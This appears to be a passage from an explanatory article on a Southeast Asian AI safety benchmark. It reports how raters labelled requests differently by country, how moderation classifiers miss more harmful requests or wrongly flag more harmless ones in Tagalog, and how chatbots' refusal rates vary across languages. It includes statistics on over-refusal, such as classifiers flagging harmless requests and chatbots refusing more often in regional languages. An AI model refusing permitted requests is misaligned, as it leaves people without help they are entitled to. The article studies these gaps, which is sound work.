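The instructions told raters that a text had to be culturally appropriate for people in the country concerned. Facebook wanted to keep moderators' own perspectives out of their decisions, whereas this test deliberately includes local norms in the correct answer. In another part of the test, Thai raters counted a request to mock the Siriraj Museum in Bangkok as harmful because they thought the description of the museum as creepy was untrue and unacceptable. A chatbot that wrote the joke would have failed by their standard, though many foreign tourists might consider it just a bad review.

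For the Philippines, the raters labelled 85 of 215 requests harmful, 83 sensitive and 47 safe. For Myanmar, they labelled 8 of 215 harmful. The requests for each country were different, so we can't conclude that Filipinos are ten times as strict. The Philippine labels also come from very few people.

But the raters considered only 13 of the 215 answers to the Philippine requests harmful. A developer who blocked everything labeled harmful would therefore refuse 85 requests if she used the request labels, but block only 13 answers if she used the answer labels. The same small group of raters can make a chatbot look strict or lenient, depending on which labels the developer uses.

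The researchers also translated 600 English requests and their answers into each language, which makes it easier to separate the effects of language from those of culture. Judging by its published scores, OpenAI's moderation tool caught about 187 of the 349 harmful requests in English but only about 78 in Tagalog. LlamaGuard-4, a classifier from Meta, wrongly flagged 23 of the 251 harmless requests in English and 64 in Tagalog. Raters' modesty is an unlikely explanation, since the requests had the same meaning in both languages, and in Tagalog one tool missed more harmful requests while the other flagged more harmless ones. Both tools probably learned from much less Tagalog than English.

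Not all chatbots became more willing to answer in Southeast Asian languages either. Of the translated requests, GPT-4.1 refused 46 percent in English and 42 percent in the regional languages, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 40 percent in English and 49 percent in the regional languages. Tasawong and colleagues call Gemini 2.0 Flash the only exception to a general rise in willingness, but in their own results GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also refused more often in the regional languages. All these chatbots are from 2025 or earlier. The researchers combined the seven languages, so the results don't show how often any of the chatbots refused a request in Tagalog.

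The chatbots' answers to requests about local culture were often less safe in the regional languages than in English. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers judged the English answers with one program and the rest with another. If the second program was stricter, it would have made the same chatbot look less safe in Tagalog or Thai.

A written instruction to respect local norms helped only some models. Tasawong and colleagues told three models to consider the relevant country's culture when deciding whether a request was harmful. A model trained on many Southeast Asian texts improved by 7.3 points out of 100 on requests in the regional languages. GPT-4o, which was less prepared for the region, got 1.5 points worse. A model has to recognise a taboo before it can follow an instruction to respect it, just as moderators in Nairobi had to know what a slur meant before they could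 apply the rule against it.

*SEA-Guard* (2026) describes an attempt to provide this knowledge by training a classifier on local material in eight languages, including Tagalog. One harmful request in the paper, which existing classifiers had let through, assumed that all Indonesians were Muslim. By that standard, a classifier should also flag a request based on what the directors of *The Cleaners* told interviewers about Filipinos.
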